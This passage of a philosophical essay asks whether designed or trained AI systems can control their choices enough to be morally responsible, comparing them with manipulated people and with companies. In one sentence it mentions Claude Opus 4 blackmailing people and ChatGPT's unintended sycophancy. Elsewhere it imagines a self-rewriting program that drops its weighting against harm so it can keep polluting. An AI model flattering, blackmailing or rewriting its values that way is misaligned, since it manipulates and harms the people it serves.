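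John Martin Fischer thinks that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists take over his adult mind, because guidance control requires the thinking that leads to the murder to be Plum's own, and it isn't. But he thinks that Ernie and the Plum who was programmed from the beginning are responsible, because neither had an earlier way of thinking for anyone to override, so the way each thinks is his own. Mele similarly says that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible.

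For machines, this is a reply to the second premise. The engineers who wrote the plant program's first objective didn't override anything, so they resemble Diana more than the dean. Strangely, though, Fischer's view also implies that if developers retrain a model that already has settled values, its old values are its own and the new ones are implanted, even if retraining replaces vicious values with decent ones. Fischer could reply that retraining is like brainwashing only if the model already had a point of view, and it is doubtful that any current model does.

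The devil's creature and Ernie were both made from nothing by somebody, yet only the creature's values look compelled. The creature can't shed its attitudes, whereas Diana builds Ernie to be very good at controlling himself. This suggests that an agent's ability to reconsider its values matters more than who made it.

The plant's program supports the same conclusion. Suppose the engineers wrote an objective that included both money and the river, but a faulty disk deleted the part about the river, so the program now scores options by money alone. Nobody designed or wanted this objective, yet the program is no more in control of its choices than if the engineers had written it on purpose. So the engineers' authorship can't be why the program lacks control. A better explanation is that the program can't question its objective, wherever that objective came from.

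### Looking for a difference between design and ordinary causes

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias try to separate manipulators from ordinary influences by identifying an action's "causal source", the factor whose presence or absence goes most reliably with the action across a range of circumstances. If you decide to go home and go, the source is usually your decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. Your decision would not be the source if a kidnapper were going to take you home whatever you decided. Deery and Nahmias think a successful manipulator is the source of the victim's actions, whereas no single influence on an ordinary person is usually so reliably linked to what that person does.

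Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that the source of an event may be something that excuses nobody. If a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, the pothole might count as the source of the crash by this standard, but the driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen therefore narrows the condition. In his version, an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if *another agent's* action is its causal source. The other agent needn't have intended the result. If Diana foresees that carrying Ernie will change what Mary values twenty years later, she manipulates Mary too, even though she is interested only in Ernie.

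Children usually meet this condition, because choosing to have a child doesn't settle the child's character. Chance, cell biology and a long evolutionary history settle much of it. A cult that indoctrinates a child from birth might settle the child's character, and Gudmunsen accepts that the child might then grow up without being responsible for much of what he or she does. Nature usually has no comparable influence on a machine's character. In 2023 Gudmunsen concluded that every existing artificial system fails the condition, including those that developers train with the usual machine learning methods. Choosing a machine's desires at random from a list wouldn't help, because somebody would have written the list. He thinks letting artificial agents evolve is the most promising way to meet the condition.

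Another of Mele's examples is a problem for the condition. In it, Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to change her exactly as the brainwashers did. Gudmunsen accepts that she is autonomous after the accident but not after the brainwashing. This is hard to believe, because if we learned that the dean was responsible after all, we could blame the dean, but we would know no more about how well Beth controls what she does now.

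Engineers are also less clearly the source of what a machine does than Gudmunsen suggests. Diana knows everything that Ernie will do, but the plant's engineers don't know what their program will do next Tuesday, because that depends on the chance of a fine and the state of the tanks. The program's estimate of the fine best explains why it discharged the waste on Tuesday instead of storing it, while the engineers best explain why it always takes the cheapest option. The program might therefore be the source of its individual choices and the engineers the source of its policy. The dispute is over whether that is enough for control.

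In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) disagrees with Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. He examines philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's and argues that each leaves room for designing a responsible agent. The replies differ in how severely they restrict the designer.

The restrictions on designers may depend on which of these positions is right. If Frankfurt is right, designers only have to build an agent with the right relation between its desires. If Fischer is right, they must also avoid overriding a way of thinking the agent already has. The condition Gudmunsen defended in 2023 is much harder to meet, because designers would have to keep their own actions from being the source of most of what the agent does. His conclusion is about what designers could build, so it counts against the claim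 that design always excuses the agent, but it is compatible with the view that no machine now in use is responsible for anything.

### Designers as parents

List compares the makers of an AI system with parents to show that the system can be an agent distinct from its designers. Parents do much to shape who their child becomes, but the adult child is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold the parents responsible for what the adult does. The comparison doesn't answer the argument from manipulation, since Beth is also an agent distinct from the dean, and List doesn't present it as an answer.

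Answering the argument requires showing that designers are more like parents than like the dean. They are in one respect, since neither parents nor designers can ask for permission beforehand. But parents have much less power over the result. A couple who want their daughter to take over the farm can praise her work and take her to cattle markets, and she may still become a dentist. Engineers who build a milking robot don't run the risk that it will pursue a different goal from the one they gave it.

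Bartek Chomanski imagines artificial people whose programmers have made them find their deepest fulfilment in serving human beings. They might be able to reflect on their desires, but it would be almost impossible for them, psychologically, to choose another career. Chomanski calls this manipulative, and Maciej Musiał goes further and says that anyone who intentionally designs an artificial person can't avoid manipulating it. They may well be right about the programmers, but manipulating someone doesn't always take away their control. Someone who flatters a rich aunt into lending him money manipulates her, but she still decides to lend it. Gudmunsen reports that both philosophers think artificial servants could be autonomous, though on accounts of autonomy that ignore an agent's history.

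### Machines that rewrite their own goals

Courtenage thinks that if a machine lacks control because it can't question its objective, letting it change the objective wouldn't help. Some computer viruses modify themselves when they estimate that antivirus software is likely to detect them, but the standard they apply was part of their original design. A machine that rewrote its standard would need another standard to do so, which would also come from the design. Courtenage calls this an infinite regress of manipulation.

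He is right about simple cases. Suppose the plant's program can change the price it puts on damage to the river, but judges each change by how much money the change would save. It will immediately cut the price from 5 to zero and go back to discharging waste, so the power to rewrite itself has only removed an obstacle to its original goal.

A program with several standards could behave differently. Suppose it tries to save money, avoid harming people and treat similar cases alike. It notices that it puts a price on dead fish but none on illness in the village, although the same water causes both. Its standard of consistency leads it to include the villagers' illness in its calculations. Later, its standard against harming people leads it to give less weight to money. It makes each change using standards it already has, but it can revise any of them in light of the others. After many such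 changes, the engineers' original choices might explain little about what the program now values.

Courtenage can still say that the first standards came from the engineers. But people don't choose their first standards either. The mercenary whom Hakli and Mäkelä describe, who gives up killing and becomes a peace activist, had to judge his old life by something already in him, such as his unease at the killing. If starting from other people's standards permanently ruled out control, he wouldn't have control either. So the regress can't show that machines are worse off than people unless there is a separate reason to think that a designed starting point is worse than an inherited one.

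The remedy fails if the engineers prevent the machine from changing one of its objectives. A program that could revise everything except the goal of saving money would be in the same position as the devil's creature.

### Weak design

Courtenage concedes that a robot's design might influence it so weakly that it would be free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose makers give it only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. They provide a broad definition of happiness and leave the robot to learn the rest from people it finds to be happy. He compares this with the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that people can act freely under the influence of others, such as teachers, if that influence stays below some threshold.

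He doesn't say where the threshold for machines would lie or what it would measure. This is a serious gap in his argument, because his conclusion applies only to machines on the wrong side of the threshold, and nobody can say which machines those are without some way of locating it.

His example suggests that a weak design is one with a very general goal, but generality seems to be the wrong measure. "Maximise profit" is extremely general and leaves the means open, yet it could still govern every decision a machine made. A system with the much narrower goal "Answer the telephone helpdesk" would have more control over its conduct than that machine if it could drop the goal when a caller was in danger. If the happiness robot could never care about anything except happiness, it might decide to drug everyone it met.

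A better measure would be what it takes for the machine to set its goal aside. This would include how wide a range of reasons could lead it to do so, how strong they would have to be, and whether the change would come from the machine's own reasoning or from an engineer. The plant's first program would score zero. People's scores would also vary, with a lifelong cult member scoring lower than most. But Ann and Beth would score the same, because their reflections would lead them to the same conclusions, so if one could give up philosophy for a good reason, the other could too. Anyone who is certain that Beth is less responsible will have to add a condition about the past.

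Gudmunsen doubts that designers could produce an autonomous agent simply by intending to. They would have to choose its parts, he says, and if the agent can't fly, burrow or survive under water, those limits trace back to the designers. But human beings can't do most of these things either, and their lack of wings doesn't threaten their control over their choices. Courtenage distinguishes limits on what an agent can do from influences on what it wants, and the limits Gudmunsen lists are of the first kind.

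### Training as incomplete design

The argument requires that machines be designed. Gudmunsen defines designing as intentionally making or modifying something physical so that it has a function, and the function must explain much of how the thing behaves. Changing one gene to protect a child from cancer doesn't count as designing the child. Centuries of selective breeding may count as designing dogs, though he considers that a borderline case. By this definition, every artificial system is designed, including the most advanced products of machine learning.

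But a thing can have a function without having the values its maker intended. A breeder may try to produce a guard dog and get one that is friendly to intruders. In the plant's program, the function and the values coincide because the engineers wrote down the objective. The developers of a language model instead write a training procedure and choose the text and the rewards. The model's habits result from that process, and many of them come from the writing of millions of people who had no thought of shaping a machine.

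Developers can shape much of what a model does and still fail to determine how it will behave in situations they didn't foresee. OpenAI didn't mean to make ChatGPT sycophantic, and Anthropic presumably didn't intend to train Claude Opus 4 to blackmail people.

This is a problem for the argument from design. If "designed" means only "made for a purpose", the third premise, that machines are designed, is true of every machine, but the second becomes doubtful, because making something for a purpose needn't settle what it will pursue. If "designed" means that the makers fixed the machine's values, the comparison with manipulation is much closer, but the third premise is clearly true only of systems like the plant's program. Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses only when it is total, which is how he exempts companies. He could reply that in a trained model, whatever the developers didn't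 settle comes from data and chance, and that neither is a source of free will.

That reply has some force, because a goal doesn't become a machine's own just because nobody meant the machine to have it. A hypnotist might try to give a man a love of opera but accidentally give him a craving for applause instead. Nobody chose the craving, including the man himself. It would be bizarre to say that he is in control of his life because the hypnotist was incompetent. Fischer makes a similar point about Ernie. He thinks Ernie's responsibility would be the same if Diana had put the zygote together by accident.

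Sycophancy that developers didn't intend is like the craving for applause. To count a goal as a model's own, we would want evidence of what the model can do with it. Suppose a model noticed that it was flattering people, judged that the flattery was bad for them, and stopped in every kind of conversation without being retrained. That would be a reason to think its later honesty was its own, even if its developers had been hoping for honesty all along.

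## Where machines differ from companies

Founders design companies too, by choosing a purpose, writing a charter and setting up procedures for reaching decisions. If a goal set by designers always removed control, companies would lack control as much as machines do, and their example would not support the argument from ranking. Courtenage avoids this result by pointing to the people inside a company.

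### Human members

Courtenage answers that a company's decisions supervene on what its members think and do, meaning that the decisions can't change unless those thoughts or actions do. The members have wills of their own, which the founders didn't design. For example, directors who come to care about the environment can rewrite the company's articles to include it. So he thinks a company's will includes its members' free will, and the company's design only partly manipulates the company. Since he holds that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, companies stay responsible.

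A machine also has people around it, such as an administrator who maintains it, a supervisor who reads its reports, and developers who can rewrite its code. Courtenage says that these people are merely associated with the machine, because they aren't parts of it. They can affect what it does, as a doctor can affect a patient, but their choices don't make up its choices. Even if its users gave it a new goal every week, it would not share their freedom.

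List agrees that people make up a company but usually only cause an AI system to exist and run. He draws a different conclusion from this, that the AI system is easier to see as a separate agent. A sceptic can suspect that a company's decisions are really its members' decisions, and List needs the results about voting to answer that suspicion. That suspicion doesn't apply to an AI system whose decisions don't supervene on anyone's. When a reviewer of his paper suggested that companies might respond to moral reasons only because their members do, List replied that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, and that a machine might do so by a different mechanism.

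Courtenage's argument requires the members' freedom to pass to the company, and it is hard to see how it does. A crowd leaving a stadium supervenes on people who are all free, yet the crowd has no free will. Courtenage would reply that a crowd lacks a company's organisation. But the better organised a company is, the more its decisions can differ from what its members choose. The chemical plant's board decided by its votes to treat the waste, although two of its three directors opposed treatment. Director B freely said that discharge was harmful and that treatment was unaffordable, but he never chose to treat the waste. If a founder instead owns every share and dictates every vote, the decision is plainly free, but it is his and not the company's.

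The most promising way out is the power to revise the company's aims. Directors who learn that villagers downstream are ill can reopen the rule about waste for a reason the rule never mentioned. If they change it through the company's procedures, the new aim belongs to the company, and the founders didn't plan it. Courtenage doesn't take this way out, because he says that the members' freedom restores responsibility and that the power to revise is only an effect of that freedom. That seems backwards. A company could have a charter that nobody can change and staff who only enter figures into a formula that the founders wrote. Its decisions would supervene on free people, but it could no more change its goal than the plant's first program could.

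In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) think that a company's human members make it harder for the company itself to be responsible. A company acts only through people, who supply its beliefs and intentions as well as its labour. If those people are to blame for a bad act, the company has an excuse, because it could not reject what they supplied. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he can only commit a crime. An AI agent can run without its programmer, so it doesn't have this excuse.

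The comparison treats the company as separate from its members and overpowered by them. The neuroscientist interferes with a man who already had a mind of his own, but a company makes decisions through its directors voting according to the rules. A fraudster who forged the board's minutes would be more like the neuroscientist.

Their example of a reformed programmer is more helpful. A racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages and later gives up his racism, but the software keeps discriminating. If every member of a racist group reformed, they would start to remove its racist policies. This gives Courtenage some support, since a company can change as its members do. But a bank whose staff have all reformed may keep using an old scoring formula because nobody has noticed what it does. Somebody has to find and correct the fault in both cases, but in the bank this is part of the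 company's own activity.

### Replacing the directors one at a time

Suppose the plant's owners replace the three directors with software, one at a time. Each program answers every question on the agenda as the director it replaced would have, and the board keeps its rules, so its rankings and decisions stay the same. This is a good test of whether human members matter in themselves, though Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, wouldn't allow it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons.

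On Courtenage's account, the board's control survives the first two replacements because one free member remains, so the manipulation is not total. It disappears with the third, although no decision changes. The two programs might always have outvoted the last human director, and it is hard to believe that a company's control over its choices depends on a person who never affects them. Courtenage could say that control fades gradually as people leave, but he would then have to give up the rule that only total manipulation excuses, and explain how much free will is enough.

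List would ask whether the board as a whole can still do what it did before. The answer depends on how much the programs copy from the directors. Suppose they copy only the directors' answers to the usual questions. The minutes look the same for years. Then the villagers write that their children are ill. The human directors would have put a new question on the agenda, but the programs file the letter without raising one. This board has lost the ability to reconsider its aims, so List could agree that it has less control than before.

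Now suppose the programs also read the letter, doubt the old rule and propose a new one whenever the directors would have done so. Someone who still thinks the board has lost control must say that control requires consciousness, or that the programs' values came from the wrong source. Either claim might be right, but each would need its own argument, because the absence of people would not by itself mean that the board had lost control.

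Putting people back on the board doesn't necessarily help, either. If three human directors had contracts that allowed them only to read out whatever result a program sent them, the board would have no more control than the program gave it.

Many machines already work with human reviewers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an organisation does, from enablers, such as designers and regulators, who make its activity possible. Companies have both, while a fully autonomous machine has only enablers. If three employees must approve each of the plant program's decisions, those employees are operators, and together with the program they form a system with human parts. When they block a discharge because a village drinks from the river, the system responds to a reason that the program alone does not respond to.

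Human review can make the overall system better, but it doesn't improve the program itself, just as a careful board doesn't improve the spreadsheet it uses. Reviewers who approve two hundred decisions an hour without reading them don't improve the system either.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also distinguish causal control, which an agent has over what it does or brings about, from moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They say an agent has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Companies can have such gaps too, for example when a firm grows so fast that its management structure no longer works. The firm might then fail to respond well to moral reasons even though every employee does.

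### Whose attitude to risk

A company can decide for itself how much risk to take, whereas a machine usually chooses on behalf of somebody else. It can be hard to say who that is, a difficulty Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. The machine might act for a low-level agent, such as its user or the person who would otherwise have made the choice, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who settles many choices at once.

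The answer affects what the machine should do. In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks that many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

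A regulator has to consider what happens if cars face this choice 100,000 times. Staying in lane leads to about 300 deaths. Changing lanes leads to about 200, with a 0.7% chance of more than 250. The same is true of Thoma's rescue centre, which can either save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Across 100 rescues, always choosing the certain option saves 100 people. Always taking the chance saves 150 on average, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. A cautious choice that looks reasonable in a single case will therefore almost certainly lead to more deaths if every machine makes it.

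Thoma assumes that the cases are independent, which is less likely to hold for machines than for people. A hundred thousand drivers make different mistakes, but cars with the same software may all misjudge distances in the same fog. That possibility gives regulators a reason for caution that the calculation leaves out.

Either view of risk can make sense for a company, depending on what it owns. If the chemical plant's owners have only one plant and 15 million in the bank, a leak costing 20 million would ruin them, and they might sensibly pay 4 million for treatment. Suppose another company has a hundred such plants, and leaks at different plants are independent. Treatment would cost it 400 million in total, while storage would cost 300 million on average and more than 400 million only about 4% of the time. This company can choose storage, and can change its policy if it sells most of its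 plants. The plant's program, by contrast, applies whatever rule for risk its owners give it.

Acting on someone else's attitude to risk doesn't remove control. A stockbroker who enjoys gambling may buy safe bonds for a nervous client and still be in full control of what she buys. Companies also act on behalf of others. A shareholder with stakes in a hundred firms may want each of them to take risks, while a manager whose job depends on one firm would rather it didn't. Unlike the program, the stockbroker can question her instructions, and she could refuse to put a client's life savings into lottery tickets.

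Thoma raises the problem only for machines that she assumes fall short of moral responsibility, so she doesn't use it to argue that machines lack control. She mainly uses it to question when designers and users can fairly be held responsible. If designers make a car risk-neutral because this saves lives overall, she thinks it may be unfair to hold a user responsible for a gamble he would never have taken. But if they let users choose cautious settings, it may be unfair to hold the designers responsible for the extra deaths.

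### Assets, punishment and reasons

When a company pollutes a river, a court can take the company's money and give it to the villagers. The plant's program owns nothing, so its owners would have to pay. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens after the harm. If the owners gave the program a bank account, it could pay a fine, but it would still rank its options exactly as before. A bankrupt polluter can't compensate anyone either, and nobody thinks he therefore had no control over what he did.

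Arbel and colleagues propose to give AI agents something like a company's assets through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Humans would own the A-corp, and AI agents would run it. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. AI agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so the agents running the A-corp would have a reason to avoid legal damages that used up those resources.

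The proposal is openly practical and doesn't depend on whether AI agents are conscious. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to generally obey the law even if none of the agents running them cares about it. They imagine a legal system that could hold only Walmart liable for an employee's murderous rampage, not the employee. They say the AI economy will be like this if the law can identify the people behind AI agents but not the agents themselves. The comparison is a good argument for having some way to deter AI agents directly. However, the plant's money-only program would make an excellent manager of an A-corp because it responds reliably to fines.

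An A-corp also resembles the plant's board after the last director has left. Its owners might choose its managers and then leave every decision to them. The villagers could sue it as they could an ordinary company, but by Courtenage's standard it would probably lack control, because its owners' choices wouldn't make up its decisions.

Bhargava and Velasquez instead doubt that there is any point in holding a machine responsible. When a court punishes a company, the shareholders usually suffer. They ask whether punishing a self-driving car would mean giving it a computer virus, and compare this to shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. They may be right that such a punishment would be pointless. But shareholders who suffer from a fine often had no say in the offence, so even in companies, those who can suffer may not be those who controlled the act.

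The ability to give reasons and respond to them has more to do with control. List borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for agents whose actions we can challenge with moral reasons and who can answer us. Well-organised companies have ethics committees and compliance departments for this purpose. Language models, unlike the plant's program, can also discuss their actions at length.

But talking about reasons isn't enough. If the villagers complained to the company, a press officer who never speaks to the board might send a thoughtful reply. The owners might also attach a chatbot to the plant's program that explains the discharge and apologises, but has no connection to the ranking. Neither reply would be evidence of control. There would be evidence if the complaint reached the board, or the part of the machine that compares the options, and changed the decision because it was a good complaint.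 Either a machine or a company could pass or fail this test.

### Why liability doesn't prove control

*Corporations Under Criminal Law* (2022) recounts that the US Supreme Court accepted criminal punishment of companies in 1909, and that sceptics still object that a company has no mind apart from the people who make it up. Lawyers get around this problem with rules such as *respondeat superior*, under which an employer answers for what its employees do as part of their jobs. Diamantis, in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, considers this an unjustifiable way to attribute mental states to companies. A court that applies the rule can convict a company without asking whether the company had any control of its own.

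Bhargava and Velasquez note that courts have also held pigs, rats, beetles and snails criminally responsible. This doesn't show that a snail controls its choices in the sense needed for blame. Being exempt from trial doesn't show a lack of control either, since a diplomat with immunity can have full control over a crime that no local court may try.

One of List's reviewers described how liability could apply to an AI system that isn't a moral agent. In negligence cases, courts judge conduct by an objective standard of what is reasonable. A system could fall short of that standard without being able to understand it, and its owner could then be liable for what it did.

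List would let people use autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or someone who legally represents it, is fit to bear responsibility. Where the system can't be a moral agent, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was careless. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects that this creates "too much responsibility", because the people who must pay are, by hypothesis, not fully responsible for the harm. Someone who runs a company has at least agreed to answer for it, but no one stands in the same relation to an AI system. If the developer's company takes on the liability, that is ordinary company responsibility and isn't specific to AI. For medicine, the reply instead proposes no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without blaming anybody.

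The reply's claim that strict liability is unfair is hasty. A dairy that took every precaution can compensate customers for contaminated milk without admitting wrongdoing, and can buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. But strict liability and no-fault insurance both separate payment from blame, so under either scheme the villagers would receive the same money whether or not the plant's program was a moral agent.

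People are drawn to blaming machines partly because they fear that otherwise nobody will be to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that a bad event doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must receive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that it is incoherent to call blame fitting when there is nobody to assign it to. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can't be a reason to do the impossible. They also warn against asking how much we would blame a human adult for the same act. A young child may be a better comparison for a machine that can't respond to moral reasons, and we can accept that a child's accident is nobody's fault. Often, though, somebody is indirectly to blame, such as an engineer who neglected a safety check.

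Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that we can learn nothing about machines from theories of company responsibility. They object partly that these theories leave no room for excuses. They say they can't easily think of a case in which a company has an excuse even though its decision doesn't match its members' attitudes.

Suppose the plant's board will discharge the waste if the waste is harmless and the tank is full. A laboratory's forged report has convinced directors A and B that the waste is harmless, while directors A and C believe that the tank is full. The board accepts both conditions by two votes to one, and the company poisons the river even though B and C each rejected one condition and oppose the discharge. The company has a good excuse because the forged report kept it from meeting List's knowledge condition.

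They are therefore too pessimistic about theories of company responsibility, but right that such theories aren't enough on their own. A good theory of companies might identify the capacities that control requires and show that an agent needn't be a single human being to have them. Someone would still have to examine each machine to see whether it has those capacities.

### Whom people blame

Experiments can test whether people treat machines as they treat companies. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer used a single scenario and varied only whether the decision-maker was an adult human, an AI system or a company. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the AI system less than the human or the company for the same decision.

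This counts against the view that ordinary people already see machines and companies as alike, but it doesn't show what difference the participants had in mind. They might have thought that the system had less control, that it didn't understand the harm, or that blaming it would achieve nothing.

Later experiments found smaller differences or none. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies of humans and machines working together. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed it, and the difference was the same size for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one partner, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. The 2026 paper on causality swapped the roles of a human and an AI system, and each participant judged both. Its results fit earlier findings that people see whoever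 carries out an act as more of a cause.

The different results need not conflict, because the studies used different scenarios and Meier and colleagues didn't compare machines with companies. The results suggest that blame depends heavily on the role an agent plays in a story.

People's views of machines may not be consistent. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research on driving aids in which participants held an AI assistant partly responsible for successes and failures, but not a navigation instrument without AI. Yet they also said that the assistant was merely a tool. Perhaps by "responsible" they meant only that it had contributed to the result, as a pothole contributes to a crash.

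Some influences on blame have nothing to do with control. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports an experiment about real-world cases such as software that labelled photographs in a racist way. Some participants read descriptions that gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they gave less to the company behind it. Such personal details may therefore reduce the blame a company receives, even though they don't help the system compare its options or respond to moral reasons.

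Appearances may matter for companies too. In *Ambiguous Actorhood*, Knight and Goldstein report that sociologists have long held that the public demands accountability from a company because it sees the company as a single actor. Knight and Goldstein ask whether this effect weakens as firms become more fragmented and harder to understand. If so, a company could attract less blame by splitting itself into subsidiaries, even if the same procedures still determined what it did.

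Stuart and Kneer say that people's willingness to blame machines can't settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. The same caution applies to companies, whose responsibility Courtenage supports partly by appeal to everyday practice. If that practice counts as evidence that companies have control, then the fact that people also blame machines must carry some weight. Someone who dismisses blame for machines as confusion needs a better reason than custom for taking blame for companies seriously.
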